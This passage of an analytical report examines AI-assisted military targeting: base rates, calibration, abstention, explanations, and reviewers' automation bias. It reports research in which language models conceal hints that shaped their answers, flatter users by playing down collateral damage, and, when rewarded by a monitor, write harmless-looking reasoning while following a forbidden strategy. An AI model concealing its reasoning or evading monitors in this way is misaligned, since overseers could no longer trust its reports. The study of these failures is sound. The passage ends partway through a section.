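The database dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual input. Under American doctrine, it is still the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists. Both lists can therefore share the same errors, which weakens the check of comparing every nomination with the no-strike list. If the database records a school as a barracks, the school will probably be missing from the no-strike list too.

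### When a language model summarises or ranks the evidence

All of these steps could run without a language model. But according to Military Times, Anthropic's Claude ranks targets within Maven by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

Errors are harder to spot in the prose that a language model returns than in a detector's label and number. The model may drop the word "possibly" from an analyst's report, or the date from a description of an image. It may add a detail that no source contains. If five reports repeat one informant's claim, the summary may present them as five confirmations. The ranking can also change with the wording of the request or the order of the documents. When a language model writes "85% confident", the number is generated text like the rest of the sentence. It should not be read as a frequency until someone has compared many such numbers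 with what was actually there.

Primer markets software that picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio, translates it and summarizes it in bullet points. Wood and colleagues warn that a poorly trained system of this kind could flag a harmless local expression as suspect. An officer who reads only the bullet points never sees the original phrase, so has little chance of noticing the mistake.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways add the risk of sycophancy, in which a model gives users the answer they seem to want, for example by playing down collateral damage when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. They note that researchers have observed such failures in experiments with frontier models. These experiments make the failures plausible in military use but don't measure how common they are there.

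The drafted legal justifications draw on the same records as the nominations, so an error in those records can affect both. In a case like Minab, the draft would competently justify an attack on a naval facility that no longer existed.

Language models could also catch such errors. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for facts that would disqualify it. One person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. The Minab school had its own website, so even a simple comparison with public information might have raised doubts about the target. Checking targets looks like a better use of the technology than ranking them, because a false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time but does not endanger anyone.

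### Why most nominations can be false

Suppose a system examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 (1%) are lawful targets. It correctly nominates 90% of the targets, or 90 objects, and wrongly nominates 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 objects. Only 90 of its 585 nominations, or 15.4%, are correct.

The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, where p is the base rate (the share of lawful targets among all objects), s is the share of targets that the model finds, and f is the share of other objects that it wrongly flags:

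Share of nominations that are correct = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

People often confuse this result with s. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening, where a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, but physicians sometimes put the figure at 80%. An officer who hears that a model "finds 90% of targets" could similarly assume that 90% of what it flags are targets.

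The base rate can matter more than the quality of the model. If half of the 10,000 objects were lawful targets, the same model would be right in 94.7% of its nominations. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) finds almost the same change, from about 16% to 95%, for a hypothetical detector of AI-written essays.

Dividing s by f gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a flag multiplies the prior odds. Here it is 18, so a flag turns odds of 1 to 99 into 18 to 99. For a nomination to be more likely right than wrong at this base rate, the ratio would have to exceed 99. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) makes this calculation for COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. With a ratio of 4.3, the projected share of violent-offence flags that are correct falls from 47% at a base rate of 17.3% to 8% at a base rate of 2%.

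The base rate may also fall during a campaign. If attacks destroy 50 of the 100 targets and the system examines the remaining objects again, it will produce 45 correct nominations and the same 495 false ones. The share of correct nominations drops to 8.3%, although the model has not changed.

The 1% is only an assumption. In practice, analysts search known bases and front lines, where lawful targets are more common, and they check the results. How much checking helps depends on whether the second source is independent of the model. If it has the same error rates as the model but its errors are unrelated, it will confirm 81 of the 90 correct nominations and about 25 of the 495 false ones, which raises the share of correct nominations from 15.4% to 77%. If it merely repeats the data the model used, the share stays at 15.4%.

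Military Times, citing Pentagon data, reports that Maven is roughly 60% accurate at identifying objects. Calculating how many of its nominations are correct would also require the false-flag rate (how often it flags objects that are not targets) and the base rate (what share of the objects it examines are targets).

### Moving the threshold

A stricter threshold produces fewer false nominations but misses more lawful targets. The table uses the same 10,000 objects and 1% base rate. Its detection and false-flag rates are invented to illustrate the trade-off, except those for the original setting.

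| Threshold | Targets found | Others wrongly flagged | Correct nominations | False nominations | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 98% | 15% | 98 | 1,485 | 6.2% |
| Original | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |
| Strict | 75% | 1% | 75 | 99 | 43.1% |
| Very strict | 50% | 0.1% | 50 | about 10 | about 83% |

Moving from the original threshold to the loose one adds eight correct nominations and 990 false ones. A headquarters under pressure to produce more targets may be tempted to make that change. Even at the very strict setting, about one nomination in six is false, so a person still has to check each entry.

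Raising the threshold also has diminishing returns. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags people who match at least a threshold number of suspicious attributes. As the threshold rises, false flags fall very rapidly. Once it exceeds the number of attributes that a real target typically matches, the number of real targets flagged also starts to fall rapidly, and the share of flags that are correct may level off or improve more slowly.

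No threshold is correct on technical grounds alone, because the choice trades missed targets against danger to civilians. A commander should make that choice and put their name to it. In practice, an engineer may have set the threshold long before, as a default.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual frequency. Of the nominations that a well-calibrated system scores at 80%, 80% are correct. One common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort N checked nominations into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share that was correct:

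ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |aᵢ − cᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of nominations in group i, aᵢ is the share of them that was correct, and cᵢ is their average stated confidence. Suppose evaluators check 200 nominations. The system gave 120 of them a confidence of 90%, but only 70% of these were correct. It gave the other 80 a confidence of 60%, and 60% were correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.12, so stated confidence was off by 12 percentage points on average. All of the error is in the high scores, which officers are most likely to trust, but the average does not show this.

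A well-calibrated model can still be useless. In the example with 10,000 objects, a model that gave every object a score of 1% would be perfectly calibrated and would find nothing. To measure calibration, someone must also establish what the nominated objects really were. If analysts check only the targets that forces attacked, they learn nothing about the nominations reviewers rejected.

Calibration also does not spread errors evenly across groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) constructs a score that is calibrated in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common threshold of 0.50, the system wrongly flags 26.7% of the people in the first group who should not be flagged, against 9.3% in the second. In targeting, civilians who live among many fighters would therefore face a higher risk of false nomination even if the scores are calibrated. Lowering the second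 group's threshold to 0.30 raises its rate to 26.9%. This makes the groups nearly equal by wrongly flagging more people, which is hardly an improvement when the error can kill them.

### When conditions change

A model that is well calibrated in testing can be badly calibrated in the field. The ICRC report cites a 2021 Defense One article about an Air Force targeting model with a supposed success rate of 90% and an actual rate closer to 25%. Even subtle differences in how sensors collect data can cause such failures.

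Sometimes only the base rate differs between testing and use. If developers test the model from the earlier example on a set in which half the objects are targets, 94.7% of its flags will be correct, but only 15.4% will be correct in a region where 1% of objects are targets. Engineers can correct the scores for this if they know the new base rate, but in war they usually have to estimate it.

Other changes are harder to correct. Snow changes how vehicles and roads look, displaced families move into buildings that soldiers have left, and opponents use camouflage, decoys and false radio signals to make old patterns useless. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Perry World House says it is almost impossible to assemble a dataset that covers every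 aspect of a military environment, and that simulations cannot fully reproduce such an environment either.

A system's use can also change. Project Maven started as a tool for analysing video, and operators later repurposed it for targeting. An error rate that is tolerable when an analyst is sorting footage may be far too high when the output goes onto a target list.

### Abstention and conformal prediction

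A system can abstain from making a recommendation when its uncertainty exceeds a set limit, and pass the case to a person as unresolved. This gives the person more information than a low score at the bottom of a list would.

Evidence from medicine suggests that abstention can reduce the harm from bad advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested it with clinicians. In cases where the AI was inaccurate, they made the right diagnosis 63% of the time alone, 53% with the AI's advice and 62% when the system withheld uncertain predictions. But abstention also led to more false negatives, in which clinicians missed conditions that were present. A false negative is a missed target in a system that looks for military vehicles, but a missed civilian in one that looks for civilians near a target. Officers using the second kind of system must therefore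 never read an abstention as "no civilians found".

Conformal prediction is one method for deciding when to abstain. Instead of a single label, it produces a set of labels that are still plausible:

1. Engineers collect n labelled cases that the model did not see in training.
2. For each case, they calculate a misfit score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
3. They choose a tolerable error rate α, sort the misfit scores from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
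4. For a new object, the system keeps every label whose misfit score does not exceed the cut-off.

With 999 cases and an α of 5%, the cut-off is the 950th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.80 and the model gives a new vehicle a 70% probability of being a military truck, 25% of being a civilian truck and 5% of being an ambulance. The misfit scores are 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95, so both kinds of truck stay in the set. A system that recommends only when every remaining label is military would abstain.

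The method guarantees that the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α. This holds even for a poor model, which produces larger sets and abstains more often. But the guarantee is an average over all objects and does not apply to each nomination. Across 10,000 objects, an α of 5% allows 500 errors on average, so all 495 false nominations in the earlier example could occur without violating the guarantee.

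Engineers can do better by calculating a separate cut-off from objects that are not lawful targets. With an α of 0.1% for that group, the system would, on average, wrongly rule out protected status for at most about 10 of the 9,900. This requires at least 999 labelled examples of such objects, and the system will probably abstain much more often.

Both versions assume exchangeability, which means roughly that the new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Changing conditions break this assumption. If an enemy starts moving troops in civilian trucks, or civilians start driving abandoned military ones, the old cut-off no longer guarantees anything, yet the sets may stay small and make the system appear as confident as before. Engineers can recalculate the cut-off with fresh labelled cases, but these are scarce in wartime and can quickly go out of date. Abstention also doesn't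 protect against a confident error in the source data, such as the Minab record.

### What must travel with a nomination

A single confidence score cannot convey all this information. The ICRC report notes that different kinds of uncertainty need different measures, and there are generally no accepted standards for presenting them to users. At least four items should stay attached to a nomination whenever it is summarised or ranked, in fields that a language model cannot rewrite.

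The data should include both the date of the newest observation and the date someone last confirmed what the object is used for. These dates can be years apart. A review that leaves an old entry unchanged should not reset the second date unless the reviewer looked at new evidence.

Whether sources are independent depends on where their information came from. Three reports based on one intercepted call count as one source, and a no-strike check that uses the same database as the nomination should not count as confirmation.

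A nomination should give a confidence range, such as "between 10% and 20% of similar nominations were correct", because a single figure of "15%" hides the uncertainty. The range should be wider when evaluators have checked few cases. The nomination should also state where and when they checked those cases, so that a reviewer can see when a figure from a desert exercise is attached to a target in a city.

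Finally, the nomination should list what nobody observed. "No civilians seen" has little value if a drone watched only the roof for 20 minutes at night. Even if the time for review is short, a reviewer needs to know the times when the building was watched, the gaps between them and the parts of the building that no sensor could see.

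## Explaining a recommendation

Dates, sources and gaps in observation show a reviewer what a nomination is based on. An explanation connects that material to the recommendation. Its content should depend on who reads it and what they have to do next.

### Who needs an explanation

An operator may have only a few minutes to check a target nomination. They need to know which observations support it, so that they can open the video and see whether the object labelled "military truck" is a military truck. An explanation that describes the model accurately but gives the operator nothing to check is of little use to them.

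The commander and the legal adviser must judge whether the facts meet the legal tests. The ICRC insists that humans make these judgments, and it thinks a commander who relies solely on one system's output is unlikely to have met the duty to assess all available information. Both people therefore need evidence from outside the system, including any sign that civilians use the building. The ICRC also warns that software which merges many analytical steps into one output can leave the user to decide only whether to trust the machine. A good explanation therefore shows those steps separately.

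An engineer looking for a fault wants to know what in the model or its data produced the output, and usually compares thousands of cases. An investigator needs to know what information the system used and what the reviewer saw at the time, so someone must have stored the explanation.

Whether a nomination is right is a separate question from why the system made it. Suppose a model flags a warehouse because it stands near the front line, and a language model then writes that trucks have been unloading ammunition there. If the video does show ammunition, the text is good evidence about the warehouse but gives the wrong reason for the model's choice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction for chatbots, whose explanations usually support an answer without describing how the model reached it.

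### Links to evidence and readable models

The simplest way to explain a recommendation is to link each claim to its source material. The system gives every video frame, recording and report an identifier, attaches that identifier to the claims that depend on the item, and lets the reviewer open the original. For a translated phone call, the reviewer can open the audio as well as the summary, and so can catch a dropped "possibly" or a missing date.

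A link only shows that a document exists. The model may not have used it, and the document may be wrong or may not support the sentence next to it. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines that found frequent unsupported statements and inaccurate sources.

An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can follow. For example, a hypothetical system might give a vehicle three points if an analyst has confirmed a mounted weapon, add one if a camera recorded it at a known base that day, and subtract three if it carries a civilian marking. The system nominates the vehicle as a target at four points. The calculation serves as the explanation, so the explanation accurately describes how the system reached its recommendation. Readers can also object to the rule itself, for instance because vehicles delivering bread to the base would get a point for being there.

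### Feature attribution

Most machine-learning models are too complicated to read this way, but feature attribution can still estimate each input's share of a score. A popular family of methods uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint payoff fairly among cooperating players. Here the players are pieces of evidence and the payoff is the model's score.

For n pieces of evidence, the contribution of piece i is

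φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of pieces that does not contain i. |S| is the number of pieces in the set, and v(S) is the model's score when it has only those pieces. The first bracket is a weight, and the second is the amount that i adds to the score of S. The result is the average amount that i adds if the pieces arrive one at a time and every order is equally likely.

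Suppose a model gives a house a score of 0.1 with neither of two reports, 0.5 with report A alone, 0.3 with report B alone and 0.9 with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A receives 0.5 and B 0.3. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

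Suppose A is an informant's report that armed men entered the house, and the informant made it up. The model has no information that the report is false, so all four scores stay the same and A still receives 0.5. The formula uses only the model's scores, and none of them measures what happened at the house. A high value means that the nomination depends heavily on A, which is a good reason to check A first but isn't evidence that A is true.

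The values can also mislead an operator about which evidence to check. If a second report repeats A and leaves the model's scores unchanged, the formula splits the credit between the two copies. Each gets about 0.23, while B rises to 0.33 and moves to the top of the list. An operator who has time to check only one item would now check B, although the nomination still depends most on the informant's story.

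Twenty pieces of evidence have more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them. Most models also cannot leave an input out, so the software has to fill the gap with data from other cases, and the choice of those cases affects the result.

Attribution is harder still when a model combines images with text or records. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that such networks often rely on whichever kind of input is easier to learn from, and that some models that read both images and text largely ignore the image. If engineers analyse each kind of input separately, the results can suggest that the model combined them when it hardly did. A nomination labelled "video and signals" might rest almost entirely on signals.

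### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the result. For example, a vehicle that scored 0.82 might have scored 0.45, below the threshold, if it had not stopped at a certain depot. The system finds these explanations by changing one input at a time and rerunning the model. The operator can then check whether the vehicle really stopped there.

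In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated why language models behave unexpectedly by changing details of the prompt and checking whether the response changed. In one case, labels misled a model about a short piece of code that produces random numbers. The model misread the code in 26 of 30 responses when two quantities were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". An engineer could test a targeting model in the same way, by changing a place name in a report and checking whether the score changes.

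Several changes may reverse a result, and the system has to choose which to show in a counterfactual explanation. The explanation describes the model, which may respond to a detail that has no military meaning. Counterfactuals may also be hard to understand. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared several kinds of explanation for loan decisions, and counterfactuals tended to lower participants' understanding of what was on the screen.

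Another method shows the operator similar past cases. The model converts each case into a list of numbers, and the system retrieves the stored cases with the closest numbers, along with what analysts later found. If two of the five nearest matches to a suspected arms store turned out to be farm buildings, the operator has a specific alternative to rule out. But cases may match for a trivial reason, such as the same camera angle, and almost any nomination will look sound if the archive holds mostly confirmed successes.

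### Are a language model's written reasons faithful?

A language model can turn all this into a paragraph that anyone can read. Many models also write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates this reasoning in the same way as any other text, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) break faithfulness into conditions. Replacing any stated step with its opposite must change the answer. The answer must actually depend on the stated steps, and the account must include every important cause. They also ask for sound reasoning, though they accept that when a model reasons badly, a faithful account will contain bad reasoning.

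Researchers test these conditions in several ways:

- They plant a hint in the question, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it.
- They delete, reverse or paraphrase a step in the reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the step probably did little work. The edited text may also confuse the model simply because it is unusual, which makes a changed answer harder to interpret.
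- They block the model's access to the question or to its own reasoning while it produces the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses such blocks to detect shortcuts that lead from question to answer without passing through the reasoning.
- They trace or alter the model's internal activity. This is the most direct test, but also expensive and hard to apply to large models.

In an early hint experiment, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, models picked up the pattern, and when it led to a wrong answer, they justified that answer in detail without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. A later study examined what happened inside a model as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate with remembered sums, but when the researchers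 asked for its method, it described the school method of carrying the one.

The largest recent test, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than model size did.

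Young found that models failed to mention a hint almost half the time when it appealed to their tendency to please the user. A headquarters could run the same test by adding to a file a line that says the commander already believes a building is a command post. Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. An officer who sees only the final answer would miss most of them. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

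*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted thoughts directly in a model's reasoning. One was that the model should leave Einstein out of its answer because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. The researchers then checked whether the model would disclose this reason. They concluded that reasoning traces affect models' answers but that models won't disclose this influence.

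Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with false ones. Any short text must leave out most of what happens in a large model. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that hint tests classed as unfaithful passed other tests of faithfulness. Allowing the models more computation also raised the share of reasoning that mentioned the hint, to as much as 90% in some settings. They also show that a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning without being explicitly mentioned there. Their objection is a good reason not to rely on one test, but an explanation that omits the decisive factor can still mislead someone reviewing a nomination, even if everything in it is true.

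Tools that read a model's internal activity have not yet solved the problem. Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour, with and without three such tools. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions for either of the two models tested. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature and the behaviour but almost never stated that one caused the other. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests where researchers deliberately trained a hidden behaviour into the model, so the result may not apply to every fault.

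Developers could also make explanations less reliable by rewarding a model for the ones reviewers like. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out a forbidden strategy.

None of these experiments used a military system, and multiple-choice questions are very different from a target file. Still, the results don't justify treating a model's written reasons as a record of what it did. It is safer to use them as a summary of linked evidence, so that the operator can check each sentence against its source. The text can then point the operator to true facts even if it misstates how the model reached its recommendation, but the engineer and the investigator will need a more reliable record of what the model did.

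### Do explanations help people catch wrong advice?

An accurate explanation may still not help the person who reads it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. An explanation ought to reduce both. If it only makes people agree more often, it reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

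Older studies gave reason to doubt that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's decisions, but adding explanations helped no more than giving the prediction alone. Newer experiments separately measure how people respond to right and wrong advice, and vary what accompanies the advice.

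Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional chatbot. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants adopted the chatbot's answer.

| What accompanied the answer | Adopted correct answers | Adopted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
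| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made participants more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on any. When the answer was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources removed most of their benefit. Participants adopted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not, but this finding is less certain because only three explanations contained contradictions. The figures for wrong answers are high because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided.

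Mishra and colleagues' experiment is closer to targeting because it studied advice that combines several kinds of data. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. An AI that was right 75% of the time assessed photographs and technical data together. One group saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the data, a written explanation, or both.

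Participants with the fullest display made the right decision 66.9% of the time, against 61.8% for those with the bare verdict. They followed correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but also overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%), so they did not get better at telling good advice from bad. The difference in overrides was not statistically significant across the four groups, but the separate verdicts on their own significantly lowered overrides, from 41.9% to 35.8%. Written explanations alone slightly improved accuracy without measurably reducing overrides of wrong advice.

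The separate verdicts from the photographs and the data influenced participants only when the two agreed. Participants took agreement as confirmation, even though the experimenters had arranged the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, participants decided much as they would have without seeing the disagreement.

Overall accuracy improved only because most of the advice was right. In the earlier example, only 90 of the 585 nominations are correct and 495 are false. If reviewers behaved like these participants, the fullest display would lead them to accept about nine more correct nominations and about 42 more false ones. At these rates, the display would increase the share of right decisions only if more than about 47% of nominations were correct. That calculation treats a missed target and an attack on civilians as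 equally bad. Officers who knew that most nominations were false would probably be more sceptical than car buyers, so these figures illustrate the danger but can't be used to predict its size.

Explanations help with some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts, and found that all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. It also found that tasks differ greatly in how much explanations can improve on people's unaided decisions. Research that Mishra and colleagues review suggests a reason: whether people can verify a claim for themselves predicts their reliance better than whether they receive an explanation. Readers can judge deceptive wording from the text itself, but they usually can't judge a claim about who lives in a house that way.

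No participant in these experiments had to approve an attack, and automation bias among military personnel needs to be studied separately. Still, a headquarters should not assume that an explanation screen makes its reviewers more careful. It can test this by including known false nominations in an exercise and counting how many the reviewers catch with and without the screen.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

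The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start, rather than use black boxes, models whose workings nobody can follow, and then try to explain them. An explanation simpler than the black box must differ from it in some cases, since otherwise it could replace the black box. Someone reading the explanation cannot tell whether their case is one of these.

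Rudin argues that carefully built simple models often predict about as well as black boxes on structured data with meaningful categories, such as a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, though developers often claim that black boxes are more accurate. In the Perry World House article, Assaad and Dorsey argue that designers should build explainability into military systems from the outset, and that models nobody can interrogate are ill-suited to military decisions.

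The best reply to Rudin is that points scores don't suit every kind of data. Nobody can write one that recognises a truck from thousands of pixels. The ICRC acknowledges that rule-based systems are more predictable and easier to explain, but notes that they are less useful for complex assessments with variables that programmers cannot encode. Barez and colleagues support work on language models that are interpretable by design, but report that these currently perform worse than ordinary models and would have to be far larger to match them, which is impractical for now.

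Critics can also point out that a model people can read may still be wrong. A points score that used the outdated record of the Minab school would have recommended the same attack. People can find a bad rule by reading the model, but to find a bad record they have to check where the inputs came from.

A system could follow Rudin's advice for part of the process. Neural networks would label the images and transcribe the audio, with a measured error rate and a link for every label. A readable rule would then combine the labels into a nomination. The output of that step can lead to someone's death, and its data are structured, so the argument that opaque models are more accurate is at its weakest. Young describes a similar method that Lyu and colleagues developed for language models. The model translates a question into a short computer program, and running the program produces the answer. The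 program is a faithful account of the calculation, although the model may have mistranslated the question. The method also fails for open-ended questions that can't be turned into a program.

Dividing the system in this way may make it less accurate, because a single large network might find combinations of clues that a readable rule misses. An armed force that accepts a black box for this reason should at least have compared the two designs on the same cases, since otherwise it is only assuming that the black box is more accurate.

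### An explanation sheet for one nomination

An explanation for a reviewer has to be short. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment with 100 participants in which longer explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied. The following sheet would fit on one page. The town, the building and all the figures are fictional.

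| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed target | Warehouse 12, on the edge of the town of Marrin; possible ammunition store |
| Status | Unresolved. A reviewer cannot approve it until an analyst answers the open questions |
| Score and track record | 0.74. Of 60 checked nominations with similar scores, 33 were correct (55%; plausible range 42% to 67%). Those sites were in open country; this one is in a town |
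| Evidence for | Drone video, 3 March, 23:40: two trucks unload long crates. Intercepted call, 2 March: a speaker mentions "deliveries" to the warehouse. Two reports quote this call; they count as one source |
| Evidence against | Town register, last year: a food wholesaler leases the building. Drone video, 4 March, 07:10: about 20 people queue at the east door, some with handcarts. No video shows guards or barriers |
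| Conflict | The night video suggests military use; the lease and the queue suggest a food store. Of 14 earlier nominations with a similar conflict, nine were false |
| What would change the result | Without the crate video, the score falls to 0.38, below the threshold of 0.60. The model did not use the lease or the morning video |
| Similar cases | Of the five closest, three were ammunition stores and one was a food depot. Nobody checked the fifth |
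| Not observed | The interior, the south side, and the whole site from 00:30 to 06:50 on 4 March |
| Dates | Newest observation: 4 March, 07:10. Last confirmation of the building's use: none on file |
| No-strike list | No match. The list and the nomination draw on the same database, so this confirms nothing |
| Open questions | What do the crates contain? Why are people queuing? |

Every entry about the building would link to the original video, audio or document. The sheet would not include a paragraph of reasons, because a fluent case for the nomination could persuade a reviewer without helping them check it. It would also leave out the Shapley values, which belong in a separate view for engineers. The reviewer would instead be told that the nomination would fail without one video, which is more useful to them.

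The "Conflict" entry follows a suggestion by Mishra and colleagues. Their participants ignored disagreement when it was shown without explanation, and gave agreement too much weight. The researchers therefore propose showing separate assessments only when they conflict, explaining the conflict, and stating what it means for reliability. Here the reviewer learns that nominations with similar conflicts have usually been false. The queue also gives the legal adviser a concrete reason to apply the presumption of civilian use.

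A separate program or analyst should search for evidence against the nomination, because the model that made it has already left out the lease and the queue. Preferably, that program or analyst would not be evaluated on the number of targets produced. If the search finds nothing, the entry should state who searched, which sources they used and how long they spent, because a blank field could mean either that the building has no civilian use or that nobody looked.

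## The human decision to accept or reject

An explanation sheet can show that a nomination is doubtful, but someone still has to reject it. Officials often present that person as the main protection against a machine's errors. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth assured senators that "humans make decisions" about lethal force (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, 2026). In September 2026 Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of Congress that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate control (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Both statements could be true, since a person can press the button for every nomination without deciding much.

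### What makes an approval a real check

A reviewer needs time to examine the evidence, including time to watch any drone video. They also need information that the nominating software did not select, and the competence to interpret what they see. Someone who doesn't know what a bakery in that district looks like from the air will not recognise one. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, called at the same hearing for specialised training for people who work with targeting systems.

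Reviewers must also be able to reject a nomination on their own authority. If a rejection needs a colonel's signature and an approval does not, tired reviewers will approve. If nobody answers in time, the nomination should lapse.

Finally, reviewers must not be penalized for refusing a strike. A headquarters can break this condition without noticing. A wrong rejection soon brings a complaint from whoever wanted the strike, while a wrong approval may never be discovered, so reviewers whose superiors count approved targets learn that a wrong approval is safer for them. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, add that someone must be able to hold the person in the loop responsible for the outcome. Both demands can be met if reviewers are held responsible for careless approvals but not for honest refusals.

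### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both in a 1999 experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. When an automated aid failed to report an event, students who had the aid noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who worked without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

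More accurate machines can make these errors more common, because people stop checking an aid that is nearly always right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make significantly more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Aversion can also be deadly, as when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system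 correctly identified an airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The Navy's investigation gave the system a smaller role, finding that its recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. In both accounts, the crew would have done better to trust the system.

A reviewer needs to trust the system about as much as its record in similar cases warrants. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn studied how reliance on AI varies with experience, using a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger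 effect, in which beginners overestimate their grasp of a subject. A short introductory course could therefore make officers more trusting of AI.

### Cadets and civilians at the same task

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains future army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

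Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. Five of these tasks were harder than the rest because the picture could completely hide one of the three features.

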